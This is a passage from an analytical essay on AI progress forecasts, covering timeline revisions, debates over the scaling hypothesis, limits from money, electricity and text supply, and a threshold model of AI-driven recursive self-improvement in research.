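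The group's dates have also moved a lot. In December 2025, a new version of its model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had, mainly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a less than 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

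Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that Anthropic redacted the most important data to protect trade secrets. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that such forecasts rely on tidy tests. It cites internal OpenAI data showing that, from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks AI completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. *Quickly, There's No Time* accepts that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

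### Whether scale is enough

These forecasts assume that more effective compute will eventually produce human-level AI. People who believe this often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that can use more computing have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding into their programs. This helped only for a while, and programs that used search or learning on a much larger scale overtook them. Sutton attributes this to researchers designing their methods as if the supply of computing were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper.

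Sutton's essay is mainly advice about which methods to look for. He does not say, as people often suppose, that today's methods would reach human-level AI if developers enlarged them enough, and he gives no rate of progress or date. Several of his examples also needed new methods, such as self-play in Go and statistical models in speech recognition. The transformer fits his advice well, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Language models as a whole fit it less obviously, because Sutton wanted systems that make discoveries themselves, and these models begin by learning from what people have written.

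The essayist Gwern made a much stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Gwern's main evidence was GPT-3, which had an old design and a simple training task but learned new tasks from a few examples. Gwern had expected the returns to be shrinking once models reached about 100 billion parameters, but they were not.

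Gwern also suggested how scale could produce general skills. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need, so memorising is easier when there is little data. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough data the general method becomes the simpler way to predict the text, and training favours it.

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun criticize the scaling hypothesis for different reasons. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws are only observed regularities and may stop holding. Marcus also argued that predicting words well is not the same as understanding, and that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models learn too little about the physical world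 from text. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model reads in training.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped start the era of large models, said in a November 2025 interview that an "age of scaling" was giving way to an "age of research". He expects bigger models to be better, but doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale alone would transform them. He thinks the main problem is that models generalise much worse than people, so they can do very well on tests and still make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

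The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that progress would hit a wall. Systems descended from GPT-3 solved a Millennium Prize problem, and METR found that progress was speeding up. But these systems also depended on new methods, especially reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning is a general method that improves with compute, so Sutton's advice to favor such methods has held up better than the claim that scale alone is enough. Nobody has published a test of that claim, which would require training a GPT-3-style model on one of today's largest budgets without the later methods.

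The objection about generalisation is harder to dismiss. Many of the most impressive results are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and the OpenAI data on real tasks suggests that AI is improving more slowly at messier work. In 2025, even Kokotajlo, who expects very rapid progress, named two plausible weaknesses of current methods: learning continuously from experience and learning from small amounts of data. If larger systems overcome both without a new idea, that would be strong evidence for Gwern's view.

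### Money, power and text

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. The largest training runs therefore use a growing share of the total. If a run uses 5 percent of the world's capacity now and both rates continue, a run of the same length will need all of it in about seven years.

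Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this growth. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, fivefold annual growth requires spending to rise 3.8-fold a year, ignoring any contribution from longer training runs. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to about $220 billion in four years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some companies, with investors paying for much of the difference. They may keep doing so if each generation of models earns enough more than the last, but spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

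Electricity may become a limit sooner. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI would account for about three-quarters of the increase. It expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to hold back growth. Five more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the world's AI computing by about 390. Even if AI's electricity use grew tenfold, each unit of electricity would have to support 39 times as much computing. Unless efficiency improves that quickly, either growth in computing will slow or the agency's projection is much too low.

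Local opposition adds to the difficulty. It led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

The supply of text has a clearer limit. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for the text's quality and some repeated use in training. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

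At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run two years later would need about 300 trillion. A single run would need the entire stock of text after about eight months if the stock were 100 trillion tokens, and after about three and a half years if it were 1,000 trillion. A tenfold difference in the stock therefore changes the date by less than three years.

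Running out of text would not stop all improvement, because developers can repeat text, generate artificial text or put more compute into reinforcement learning. All of these still need chips and electricity. Shortages of power and money therefore threaten compute-based forecasts more seriously than a shortage of text, which mainly affects one use of compute.

### Whether AI software can improve itself

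If compute stopped growing, AI might still improve by finding better methods for itself. A better model would do better research, which would make training more efficient and produce a still better model on the same chips. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

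However, AI can contribute to its own research without causing runaway progress. Good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement has to increase research effort enough to make up for this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. This happens when

r × s × k > 1

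Here r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index, and k is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e. The paper sets r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and k at 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains itself if s is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

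For comparison, Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The company's best models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineering is only part of research. The paper concludes that the loop was below the threshold but getting stronger.

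A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. With these numbers, its strength is about 0.56. If a company increases its research effort by 1 percent, the resulting improvement adds another 0.56 percent, which adds a further 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled is therefore not enough to show that the acceleration has become self-sustaining.

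The paper's conclusion also depends on how fast methods have been improving, and researchers disagree about that rate. The table shows the calculation for different rates, with the other numbers kept the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Increase in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (the paper's figure for Gundlach and colleagues' estimate at frontier scale) | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 15% |
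| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 7% |

At the highest rate, an increase of 9 percent per point would be enough. The uncertainty that spoiled Cotra's forecast therefore affects this one too.

The loop may also run only for a while. Suppose half the cost of training comes from programs that AI can improve and half from parts that it cannot. Even if AI eliminated the first half, the total cost would only halve. In a July 2026 experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but gained little more after spending a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed. AI might also get much better at research tasks with clear scores without improving as much at other work.

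### How much computing new ideas need

AI researchers also need computing to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other development work. If a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a day, having ten times as many AI researchers will not let it run 1,000, but it could still benefit if they chose better experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, the fastest acceleration usually depends on choosing experiments well, and it occurs only if AI improves at this faster than good ideas become harder to find. An attempt to measure how well extra research labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

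Many past ideas for improving AI needed little computing to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight graphics processors. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they did the same arithmetic more efficiently. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not dramatically slow the discovery of better methods.

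These figures probably understate the computing behind the innovations. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each one, which leaves out most failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed substantial training, the amount reported is also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in this group will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But researchers with less computing would probably use it more carefully.

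Some ideas also take much more compute to benefit from than to find. The transformer took little compute to develop, but much of its advantage over the LSTM appears only in large training runs. With fixed compute, AI researchers might find many methods like this but be unable to use them fully, or even to tell which ones work at large scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counters that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as university researchers already do to some extent. If this is right, the historical record underestimates what research could achieve with fixed compute, but no large laboratory has had to work that way long enough to show by how much.

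METR's investigation at Anthropic examined these bottlenecks directly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The industry's computing supply was also growing rapidly during the investigation, so METR could not test how much AI would improve from better software without that growth.
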